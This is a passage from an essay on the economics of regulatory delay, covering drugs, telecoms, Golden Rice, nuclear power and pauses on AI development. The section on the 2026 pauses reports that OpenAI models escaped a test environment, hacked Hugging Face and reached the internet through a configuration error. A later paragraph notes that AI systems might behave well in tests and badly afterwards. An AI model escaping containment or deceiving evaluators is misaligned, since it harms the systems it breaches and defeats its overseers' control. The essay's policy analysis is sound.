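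The weakest part of the calculation is the prediction of 41 drugs a year. Firms introduced 63 new drugs in 1959 but only 27 in the worst year just before the amendments, so the number had already fallen by more than half without them. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery. If the number had stayed at 27, the law would have prevented about 11 drugs a year, not 25. A comparison with Britain gives some support to his estimate. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This suggests that the American rules reduced innovation by a lot, though perhaps by less than the model implies.

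Peltzman also assumed the missing drugs would never arrive. If they had all arrived three years late, society would have lost about a quarter of their value at his discount rate, or roughly $100 million for each year's drugs instead of $400 million. His data cannot show how many of the drugs were late and how many the firms had abandoned.

He left drug safety out of the article. If society valued each death avoided at $1 million, the amendments would have had to prevent about 330 to 400 deaths a year to offset the loss he calculated. They may or may not have done so, but the amendments exist because of thalidomide, and any judgment of them has to include the harm that better testing prevents. An essay on the Cato Institute's website describes how coldly policymakers received such evaluations. It points out that approving a drug depends on values that are hard to quantify and on risks and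 benefits that nobody knows precisely.

### The price of faster review

The later Prescription Drug User Fee Acts made it possible to study the opposite change, faster review. Drug makers paid fees when they submitted a drug, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate what patients gained from the speed and what they lost in safety.

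They found that the acts benefited producers by $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers by $7 billion to $20 billion, and that the earlier access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 life years. They estimated that at most 56,000 life years were lost, assuming that the acts caused every safety withdrawal since they began and that none of the withdrawn drugs had helped anyone. Even so, the lowest estimate of the gain is 2.5 times the highest estimate of the loss.

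This is better evidence than Peltzman's on whether regulators should move faster, because it includes harm from faster decisions as well as harm from delay. It also comes closer to answering Katzman's objection that a link between wealth and health over a century is weak evidence of what one more rule would do. But Tomas Philipson and his colleagues converted an economic gain into life years rather than counting survivors, so the health figure depends on what people paid for the drugs and on the assumed monetary value of a year of life.

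The upper limit on harm also covers only drugs that the makers or the FDA withdrew. It misses any harm from drugs that stayed on sale because nobody had noticed the danger or doctors thought it worth accepting. The margin is narrower in dollars. Philipson and Sun put the total gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest gain is only slightly above the highest cost, and the 2008 article's own lowest total gain, $14 billion, is below it.

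The acts sped up the review of drugs that firms had already tested, and they brought in money as well as setting deadlines. A government that shortened the trials, or that imposed deadlines without paying for more reviewers, could not assume it would get the same result.

### Voice mail and mobile telephones

The best-known estimate outside medicine comes from Jerry Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). He studied two services that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, had delayed.

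He treats a product that isn't yet available as if its price were too high for anyone to buy it. He estimates the lowest such price, called the *virtual price*, and counts the product's arrival as a price cut from there to the actual price. In his most cautious estimate for voice mail, the virtual price is $13 a month and the actual price is $8. Subscribers gain between nothing and $5 a month, depending on how much they value the service, for an average of $2.50. With 16 million subscribers, that comes to $480 million a year. His preferred estimate, which allows for some customers valuing the service much more highly, is $1.27 billion.

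In 1981 AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, asked to offer voice mail as part of its ordinary service. The FCC refused because it feared that telephone customers would subsidise the new business. Hausman complains that the FCC never compared that risk with what customers would lose by not having voice mail.

His estimates for mobile phones are much larger. He says the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T, its rivals or both. He blames this indecision for a delay of seven to ten years, during which companies in Scandinavia and Japan offered mobile service with equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented. He estimates that by the mid-1990s Americans were gaining $31 billion to $50 billion a year from mobile phones, and that the delay had cost them nearly $100 billion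 in total.

No one could observe demand for a phone that was not on sale, so Hausman imagined that by 1983 people had been able to buy mobile phones for ten years. The result depends heavily on what he assumes about them:

| Assumed market in 1983 | Welfare lost that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and number of users as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Higher price, because chips were worse and dearer | $33.5 billion |
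| Higher price and half as much demand | $16.7 billion |

Even the lowest figure may be too high. Mobile phones spread after 1983 partly because microprocessors became much better and cheaper. An earlier licence would not have made those chips available ten years sooner, so a phone launched in the 1970s might have stayed a luxury for a decade.

In a comment printed with Hausman's paper, the economist Ariel Pakes doubted the statistical method because it relies on guesses about what people would pay at prices nobody has seen. He still found the cautious estimates believable. He wrote that it was hard to imagine the business traveller who most valued a mobile phone refusing to pay $100 a month for it. Pakes thought losses of around $20 billion justified a close look at how the FCC handled new products.

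He also asked whether the delay had brought any benefits. Without it, a company that sold both mobile and ordinary phones might have raised the price of the older service, or an early start might have given one firm a lasting monopoly. Pakes thought a well-meaning regulator could have kept such harms small. Hausman's cases are good evidence that delaying a useful product can be very expensive, but neither involved a danger to anyone's life, so they are little help to a safety regulator deciding whether a delay is worth the expense.

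### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half die within a year of going blind. Scientists had a prototype by 1999 and expected commercial varieties by 2002. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimate that India lost about 1.4 million life years over the next ten years because the rice was not approved, or just over 2 million without discounting.

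The estimated loss of 1.4 million years is measured in *disability-adjusted life years*, which combine the years children lost to early death with the years they lived in poor health. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman classify about 74 percent of the health benefits as irreversible because they come from preventing deaths, blindness and eye scarring. The rest come from preventing illnesses that a child can recover from.

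The calculation uses a pessimistic scenario in which not everyone in India eats Golden Rice and it saves about 204,000 life years a year, roughly 9 percent of those the country loses to the deficiency. Under the more optimistic assumptions, the benefit would be about seven times as large. All these figures are forecasts, because nobody had observed how many farmers would grow a yellow rice or how many families would give it to their children.

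Wesseler and Zilberman estimate how large a cost India's government must have feared to justify the wait. Even valuing a life year at only $500, they put the net benefit of introducing the rice at $2.76 billion. They assume the government fears some further cost, expects to learn in ten years whether the fear is justified, and thinks there is an even chance that it is not. Waiting is then worth only $1.07 billion, because the benefits come later and may not come at all. The government would therefore wait only if it put the feared cost at more than about $1.7 billion, the difference between the two. They call this figure a measure of the opposition's economic power.

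The evidence does not support that last step. The model works backwards from the delay, so it gives the same $1.7 billion whether officials gave in to campaigners, had doubts of their own or were slow with the paperwork. It also assumes that officials had a product they could have approved in 2002.

Wesseler and Zilberman's own account gives some reason to doubt that. Breeders kept developing lines with more beta-carotene, and the content ranges across lines from 1.6 to 35 micrograms per gram of rice. The research they cite on how well the body absorbs beta-carotene from the rice dates from 2009 and 2012. If a useful variety could not have reached farmers until 2008, the lack of approval could explain at most four of the ten years, or about 800,000 of the 2 million undiscounted life years. But regulation may have caused some of the technical delay too, since regulators wanted developers to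 remove certain marker genes, which took a lot of time and effort.

Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would need to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that Greenpeace treated the rice as a child's only source of vitamin A. They add that supplements and better diets, which opponents recommend instead, had been available for years without solving vitamin A deficiency.

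In a 2016 reply to their critics, *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?*, Wesseler and Zilberman blame "misguided regulations" and stand by their main conclusion. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* goes further and uses the estimate to blame campaigners for the losses. It says that, apart from regulatory approval, the rice was "ready to start saving millions of lives". If the rice was not ready, campaigners can't be blamed for losses in the years when breeders were still working on it. Blaming them for losses in any later years requires showing that officials would have approved the rice without the campaigning.

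### What people got back

None of these economists followed the delayed technology long enough to measure whether welfare returned to the path it would have taken without the delay. The last column of this table is therefore a judgment based on what each product does.

| Delay | Losses nobody can undo | Did the technology arrive? | Did welfare return to its old path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines after 1962 | Deaths and lasting disability among patients who went without | Some drugs late, others perhaps never | Probably for the late drugs, not for the abandoned ones |
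| Slow review before the user fees | The same, among patients who were waiting for approval | Yes | Probably, for people who fell ill later |
| Voice mail | Few, since customers mostly lost convenience | Yes, in 1990 | Probably, within a few years |
| Mobile phones | Mostly none, though a few people may have died because they could not call for help | Yes, from 1983 | Probably, unless later inventions were also late |
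| Golden Rice in India, 2002–2012 | Deaths and blindness among children | Not by 2012 | No |

Mobile phones account for the largest dollar loss in the table, but hardly any of that loss was irreversible in the sense that matters most to critics of precaution. People went without calls they would have paid for, but they lived to buy phones later, and money could have made up for much of the wait. Ten years of delay to Golden Rice come to only about $700 million at $500 per life year, about 140 times less than the figure for phones. Golden Rice is still a much stronger example of irreversible harm, because most of the loss consists of children's lives and sight.

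A delay can also affect people long after it ends. Wesseler and Zilberman cite research linking poor nutrition in early childhood to weaker schooling, lower test scores and worse results at work. A child who lacked vitamin A in 2005 may still earn less in 2050, even if every child born after 2012 eats well. National income would return to its earlier trend only once that generation had retired.

Delay may also discourage later inventions. Pakes notes that Hausman leaves out the products that firms never developed because they had seen regulators hold up earlier ones. This effect, which resembles Romer's argument about goods that never appear, is the most likely way for a delay to one product to do lasting harm to the economy, but it is also the hardest to measure. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, offers some evidence. When Indiana moved away from a system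 that fixed telephone companies' rate of return, new services were created three times as fast and approval delays almost disappeared. The study predicts that the company would have introduced twelve times as many services if the lighter rules had applied throughout. It doesn't measure how much each service was worth, so many of the missing ones may have been trivial.

### Deciding when a delay began

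The measured length of a regulatory delay depends on the starting date. Hausman says at one point that voice mail arrived more than ten years after AT&T first proposed it, and elsewhere that it would have arrived five to seven years sooner without the FCC and the courts. At his full value of $1.27 billion a year, ten years of delay cost $12.7 billion and five years cost $6.35 billion. The shorter period seems the better measure, because a proposal is not a finished service.

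It is also difficult to say which rule was responsible. Shortly after the FCC rejected AT&T's request, the court judgment that broke up the company banned its local successors from offering voice mail at all. For several years, removing either obstacle alone would have made no difference. The FCC reversed its decision in 1986, but customers had to wait until the court lifted its ban in 1988. An analyst who attributed the full loss to each rule would count it twice, and one who asked only what would have happened without the FCC's ban might conclude that it did no harm for most of the period.

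Firms also contributed to the delays. Hausman describes how companies that fear a new service can use the approval process to slow it down. AT&T argued for a monopoly on mobile phones in each city, while its rivals wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out of the market. The FCC's procedures let this dispute drag on, but the companies' own ambitions caused some of the delay, and different rules might have moved the fight to the courts.

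A comparison group helps with these problems. Peltzman could compare American drug firms with British ones, and the Indiana study could compare the same company under two sets of rules. Wesseler and Zilberman had no such comparison for Golden Rice, because no country had approved it by the end of the period they studied. Nobody was growing it commercially, so they could not check when it would have been ready, how fast it would have spread or whether it would have worked outside a trial.

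### Studying only the successes

Economists estimate the cost of delaying mobile phones because the phones became enormously popular, and hardly anyone makes such estimates for products that failed. Hausman mentions the Picturephone, a video telephone service that AT&T and another company offered in the 1990s. Few people wanted it, so a ten-year delay by the FCC would have caused almost no loss.

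People often cannot tell at the time which kind of product they are looking at. In the early 1980s, AT&T predicted that about 1 million Americans would have mobile phones in 1999. By the end of 1996, 42 million did. Hausman later calculated what Americans lost from the delay, but the best forecast available at the time would have led the FCC to expect a small fraction of that loss.

Critics of precaution have a good answer to part of this, which is that failed products do not reduce the loss from delaying a successful one. Suppose a rule delays ten new products by a year. Nine are worthless, and the tenth would have brought benefits of $50 billion in that year. The average loss is $5 billion per product, so someone who studies only the tenth and expects the next one to be like it will overestimate the loss tenfold. But the rule still cost society $50 billion. Because nobody could identify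 the valuable product in advance, a rule that applied to every product was bound to delay it.

The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose one of the nine would have done $80 billion of damage and the year's delay was long enough to reveal the danger. The rule would then have been worth having, but a study of only the successful product would never show it. Defenders of precaution are selective too when they cite thalidomide but not the useful drugs that reached patients late. A fair test would count what every product held back by a regulator did or would have done, including the forgotten ones. Of the estimates here, the one for faster drug review comes closest, because it covers drugs that doctors later stopped using as well as those that worked.

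Even a complete list would leave out the worst possible outcome, human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it. The historical record can show how often new drugs, phones and crops did ordinary harm, but it would contain no case of extinction whether the risk had been negligible or quite high.

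## When a temporary delay becomes permanent

The case for delay assumes that society eventually adopts the technology. Americans eventually got voice mail and mobile phones. But India still had no Golden Rice after ten years, and some of the medicines missing after 1962 may never have reached anyone. If a delay might never end, its defenders cannot assume that the benefits will come later.

In the two-period example, adopting the technology immediately was worth 55 and waiting was worth 95. Now suppose there is a chance q that society never adopts the technology, even after learning that it is safe. Waiting is then worth 95 × (1 − q), which falls below 55 once q exceeds about 42 percent.

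Few pauses seem that likely to last forever, so a defender of delay might find this reassuring. But the threshold depends on the size of the later benefit, which made no difference while society was certain to collect it:

| Later benefit if the technology is safe | Adopt now | Wait, then certainly adopt if safe | Chance of never adopting that cancels the advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 95 | 42% |
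| 1,000 | 910 | 950 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,460 | 9,500 | 0.42% |

A critic who expects enormous benefits therefore has reason to fear even a small chance of a lasting ban. However, the table keeps the loss from a dangerous technology fixed at 1,000. If the loss is instead ten times the later benefit, as in the original example, the threshold rises as the stakes grow, from 42 percent to about 53 percent. Increasing only the benefit is misleading, because a technology that could transform the world might also do far more damage than an ordinary one.

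The probability q also covers only technologies that turn out to be safe. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests is still in force, and hardly anyone thinks it should have expired.

### Restrictions that ended and restrictions that lasted

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their letter called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and the FDA approved insulin made with the technique in 1982. The scientists who paused wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had good reason to work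 out how to resume them.

The US government's pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. In October 2014, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while officials worked out how to review them. It allowed funding again in December 2017 under a new review procedure. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Even a pause that ends may discourage young scientists from entering a field, because they cannot be sure it won't be paused again.

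The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land in 1973, mainly because of sonic booms. The ban had no end date, and it limited speed instead of noise, so even a quiet supersonic aircraft would have broken it. Manufacturers had little reason to develop an aircraft they could not sell for domestic routes, and without such an aircraft few people had a reason to campaign against the ban. In June 2025, an executive order directed the FAA to repeal the ban and set noise standards instead. The ban probably explains only part of the delay, though. Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic at supersonic speed, but it burned so much fuel that few passengers could afford a ticket, and airlines retired it in 2003.

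A delay can also persist without a ban. American regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Demand for electricity had slowed, building costs had risen, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 strengthened public opposition. A Georgia utility later built two reactors at its Vogtle plant. They started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget, partly because American suppliers and builders were out of practice. Overruns like these discourage new orders, so the industry has little chance to relearn the work.

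Accidents at working reactors did much to turn the public against nuclear power, so its history doesn't simply favour early adoption. Introducing a technology early to avoid a lasting ban may cause an accident that leads to one. The figure of 55 for adopting immediately leaves out this possibility. It would be lower if an early accident led governments to abandon safe versions of the technology too.

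In Germany, a temporary pause led to the permanent closure of the country's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government announced a three-month suspension of its plan to extend the reactors' lives and took the oldest ones offline. That summer, parliament voted to close them all, and the last three shut down in April 2023. The three-month limit made little difference because Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had already passed one law to phase out nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power used the pause to get a decision they had sought for decades.

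These are well-known cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often pauses become permanent. But they suggest that a pause is easier to end if the people who could end it want the technology and know what they are waiting for.

### How an AI pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways, besides postponing the benefits, that a pause on AI or a campaign for one could backfire. In one, governments introduce a brief moratorium that turns into a "de facto permaban", or keep extending it without formally making it permanent.

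Bostrom suggests two ways a temporary delay could become permanent. People often put off something unpleasant when the moment arrives, like a swimmer who balks at cold water, and officials could do the same each time the launch date for superintelligence came round. Alternatively, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting a few more decades is in their interest. By the time those decades have passed, others have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

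A pause could also make restarting more dangerous. If governments stop companies from training more capable AI while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, with little time to learn from intermediate systems. This is often called an *overhang*. The leap may be bigger the longer the pause lasts, which gives officials another reason to extend the pause.

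Progress in computing and algorithms makes a pause on AI harder to enforce over time. Suppose training a dangerous AI system costs $1 billion when the pause begins. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years and better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, the same training costs about $60,000 ten years later. Inspectors who once watched a few data centres would have to watch almost every small business. Both rates are assumptions, and a pause would probably slow them by reducing demand for chips and the number of researchers. But if progress continued, a government would need much greater powers to maintain the pause than it had at the start.

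Bostrom fears that a control apparatus built to enforce a ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. Officials with such powers may be reluctant to lift the ban that justifies them. However, advanced AI could also lead to totalitarianism without a ban. The blog post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes an interview in which he discusses how AI could make surveillance more effective and entrench a tyranny.

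Several of the other failures on Bostrom's list would let work continue during a pause. It might move to less scrupulous developers, to secret programmes, or to the military if a ban exempted national security. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and leave people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good. Bostrom calls these dangers plausible but gives no probabilities, so his list cannot be used to estimate the chance of a permanent ban.

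He explains why some pauses are more likely to last than others. If the leading developer slows down on its own, its pause ends when a competitor catches up, which may be too soon to make the technology much safer. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it follows a campaign that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. An international prohibition has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because strict enforcement would leave nowhere for the work to continue.

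### The pauses of 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were voluntary and short. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold longer. In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company said it first wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as people intend.

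In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

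OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to resume training. In a separate review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

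Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing the first stage of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), so the company is unlikely to lose the skills it needs to restart.

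None of these pauses looks likely to become permanent. Competition seems more likely to end them before researchers have learned enough. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make as much progress in the rest of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

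Amodei (2026) had hoped for a much longer delay. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In terms of the two-period example, waiting in 2023 would have revealed almost nothing.

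A company that slowed down alone for a year or two would lose its lead, so Amodei wants companies and governments in democratic countries to coordinate, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But by Bostrom's reasoning, the laws and agreements that could make a slowdown last two years could also make it last much longer.

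Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill's supporters cannot argue that society will get the benefits later. They have to argue that superintelligence will never be safe enough to build, or that people can do without it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people such a system could become. Governments could raise a flexible limit as evidence improved, though they might also find reasons never to do so.

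### End dates and conditions for resuming

The simplest protection against a permanent ban is an end date. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the ban, whereas without one, opponents must win a vote to lift it. If a legislature must renew a ban every year and has a 90 percent chance of doing so each time, the ban has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten renewals and a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty. But if renewal becomes routine and the yearly chance rises to 99 percent, the ban has a 61 percent chance of surviving fifty. In 1996, the US Congress first barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, in a one-year budget measure that it then renewed for decades.

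An end date can also arrive before anyone has learned whether the technology is safe. In the two-period example, adopting after a pause that reveals nothing is still worth 45, while a permanent ban is worth 0. But if the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, adopting after the same pause is worth −405, so a permanent ban is better. An automatic end date therefore makes more sense for a technology whose worst outcome is limited than for one that might kill everyone.

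The alternative is to state what has to happen before work resumes. OpenAI's September pause ended when the company had fixed particular flaws, and the gain-of-function pause ended when officials had a review procedure. But developers might never be able to prove an AI system harmless, because it might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, so a rule that required such proof could amount to a permanent ban. Bostrom thinks that allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but he doubts that officials could define those standards precisely enough.

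Amodei's proposed law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If the law set no limit on extensions, a cautious agency could turn the 90 days into years. Limiting the agency to, say, three extensions before the legislature had to vote would make it harder to impose a lasting ban by accident.

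It also matters who judges whether developers have met the conditions. A company that profits from resuming may be satisfied too easily, and an agency that takes the blame for accidents may never be satisfied. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Outside evaluators could help by publishing their findings, which would make both premature resumption and needless delay easier to see.

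### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

A permanent ban on a sufficiently important technology might itself be an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible productivity and control over nature. If superintelligence is necessary for that, or for most of what people could achieve, banning it forever would drastically reduce humanity's potential.

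If this is right, the counter-reply no longer clearly favours delay, because both choices could lead to a loss society never recovers from. Defenders of delay would have to show that a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from AI by more than it raises the chance of permanent stagnation. Suppose a pause cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 but creates a 2 percent chance of a permanent ban. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the pause reduces the total chance of a permanent loss from 10 percent to about 6.

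Critics of delay still have to explain why the ban would never end. Extinction is permanent, but people living under a ban could repeal it, and governments rarely keep the same policy for even a few centuries. If a ban had only a 1 percent chance of ending each century, it would probably end within about 7,000 years. On an impersonal view, that delay might be a small loss compared with millions of years of later progress. On a person-affecting view, a ban that outlasts everyone now alive is as good as permanent, and a ban of eighty or ninety years would outlast most of today's adults.

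A world government that could detect and crush all opposition might keep a ban in place for much longer. People would then have lost both the technology and control of their future, which would be hard to distinguish from the permanent loss of control that a pause on AI is meant to prevent.

A ban could also become permanent if humanity died out before lifting it. If the ban had a 1 percent chance of ending each century, and a disaster had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each century, there would be about a 50 percent chance that people never got to use the technology.

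## Dangers that continue while a technology is held back

Disasters like these matter even if a ban does not last for centuries. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are dangers now, and if a new technology could protect people against them, every year without it leaves humanity exposed. Delay might then raise the chance of extinction, the outcome its defenders most want to avoid.

*Background risk* is the yearly danger that continues as long as nobody deploys a technology. *Transition risk* is the one-off danger of introducing it. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 1 percent over ten years and 9.5 percent over a century. Transition risk does not grow with time this way, and it may shrink if researchers use the delay to make the technology safer.

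### How long to wait

Suppose that a safe transition would end the background risk for good, and that the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Society should then keep waiting as long as

p′/p > b

where p is the chance that the transition would go safely if it happened now, p′ is the yearly increase in that chance, and b is the yearly background risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits this condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom. It ignores the ordinary deaths that Bostrom also counts as a danger of waiting.

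For example, the transition risk might be 10 percent today and fall by 5 percent of its value each year, to 9.5 percent next year. The chance of a safe transition would then rise from 90 to 90.5 percent in the first year, a relative gain of about 0.56 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, waiting loses more than it gains from the start. If it is 0.1 percent, society should wait about 33 years, until the transition risk is down to 2 percent and the gain from another year of safety work only just offsets another year of background risk.

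| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk by then | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 78 years | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| 0.3% | 11 years | 5.7% | 91.2% |
| 1% | None | 10% | 90.0% |

Introducing the technology immediately gives a 90 percent chance in every row. Waiting 33 years with a background risk of 1 percent would cut that chance to 71 percent.

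How long to wait also depends on how fast the technology gets safer. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, the best wait is about 10 years if the transition risk falls by 1 percent a year, 33 years if it falls by 5 percent, and 15 years if it falls by 20 percent. The wait is longest at the middle rate because slow progress gains too little safety to justify a long delay, while fast progress soon removes most of the risk. If nobody works on safety during the delay, there is no reason to wait.

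For AI, the rate at which safety improves is mostly guesswork. Li Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His scenario uses the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent if companies develop it at full speed. Under a plan in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8 percent, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its safety limit and deadline.

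Gan also separates the danger of operating the current model from the danger of building a stronger one. A slowdown adds months of the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second. A pause prevents the second only while it lasts, and people keep using existing models in the meantime. If companies used all their computing power to serve customers during a pause, it would prolong exposure to the current model's dangers without making the next model safer.

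### How large the background risk is

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes give little reason to hurry. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests it is below 1 in 870,000.

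Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction had been very likely each year, a species that survived to develop science would usually have done so early, and would therefore have a short history. The bias becomes serious only if science needs a long, nearly fixed period to develop, which they find implausible.

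In the example above, even a background risk of 1 in 14,000 implies a wait of 85 years, and a risk of 1 in 870,000 implies a wait of 168 years. An argument for haste therefore has to rely on human-made dangers, and 200,000 years of human survival provide almost no evidence about those.

Economists often assume a human-made risk of 0.1 percent a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. It is 870 times the lowest of the three natural limits, but nobody has measured it. The best wait is 33 years if the risk is 0.1 percent, 78 years if it is 0.01 percent, and zero if it is 1 percent, so people who disagree about the background risk cannot use the rule to settle how long to wait.

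If nearly all background risk is human-made, most of it comes from earlier technological progress, so critics of haste can reasonably ask why more progress should be the remedy. Slowing technology in general would delay new weapons but would not remove existing ones, and some dangers would keep growing if only one technology were delayed. A pause on AI, for example, would not stop biologists from learning how to make viruses more dangerous.

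A danger that continues whether or not society adopts a technology gives no reason to adopt it sooner. Suppose the total background risk is 1 percent a year, but even a safe version of a new technology would remove only 0.3 points of it and add 0.2 points of lasting danger. The calculation should then use the net reduction of 0.1 points instead of the full 1 percent, which changes the best wait from zero to 33 years. Likewise, an estimate of total extinction risk that includes the danger from advanced AI cannot be used as the background risk of delaying AI, because much of that danger comes from building it.

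### Getting through a dangerous period faster

The rule concerns one technology, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider what happens if all technology advances faster. They first assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. Humanity must then pass through every level on its way to a safer one, and the total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across all levels.

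If society takes 100 years to pass through the dangerous levels of technology, with a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, its chance of getting through is about 82 percent. That chance rises to 90 percent if society moves twice as fast and falls to 67 percent if it moves half as fast. If society stops partway, the danger continues until a catastrophe happens. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner add that sending the world back to 1924 would not help for long, since people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

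Faster growth can lower the total risk in this model even when it raises the risk this year, because a faster-growing society reaches the most dangerous stage sooner but also leaves it sooner. People living when it reaches that stage may believe that growth is making them less safe, which is true in the short run.

This assumes that a safer period lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, though the pace can still affect when it happens. A society that stagnated at a risk of 0.01 percent a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that grew quickly but then faced a permanent risk of 0.1 percent a year could expect only 1,000. Toby Ord's question of whether faster progress also brings forward humanity's end matters most in that case.

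### Why richer societies might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer period because people give up more for safety as they get richer. *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress, says that people now sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago. A poor society urgently needs extra income, so it accepts dangerous technologies. In a rich society, extra consumption adds little to people's lives, and they have more to lose by dying.

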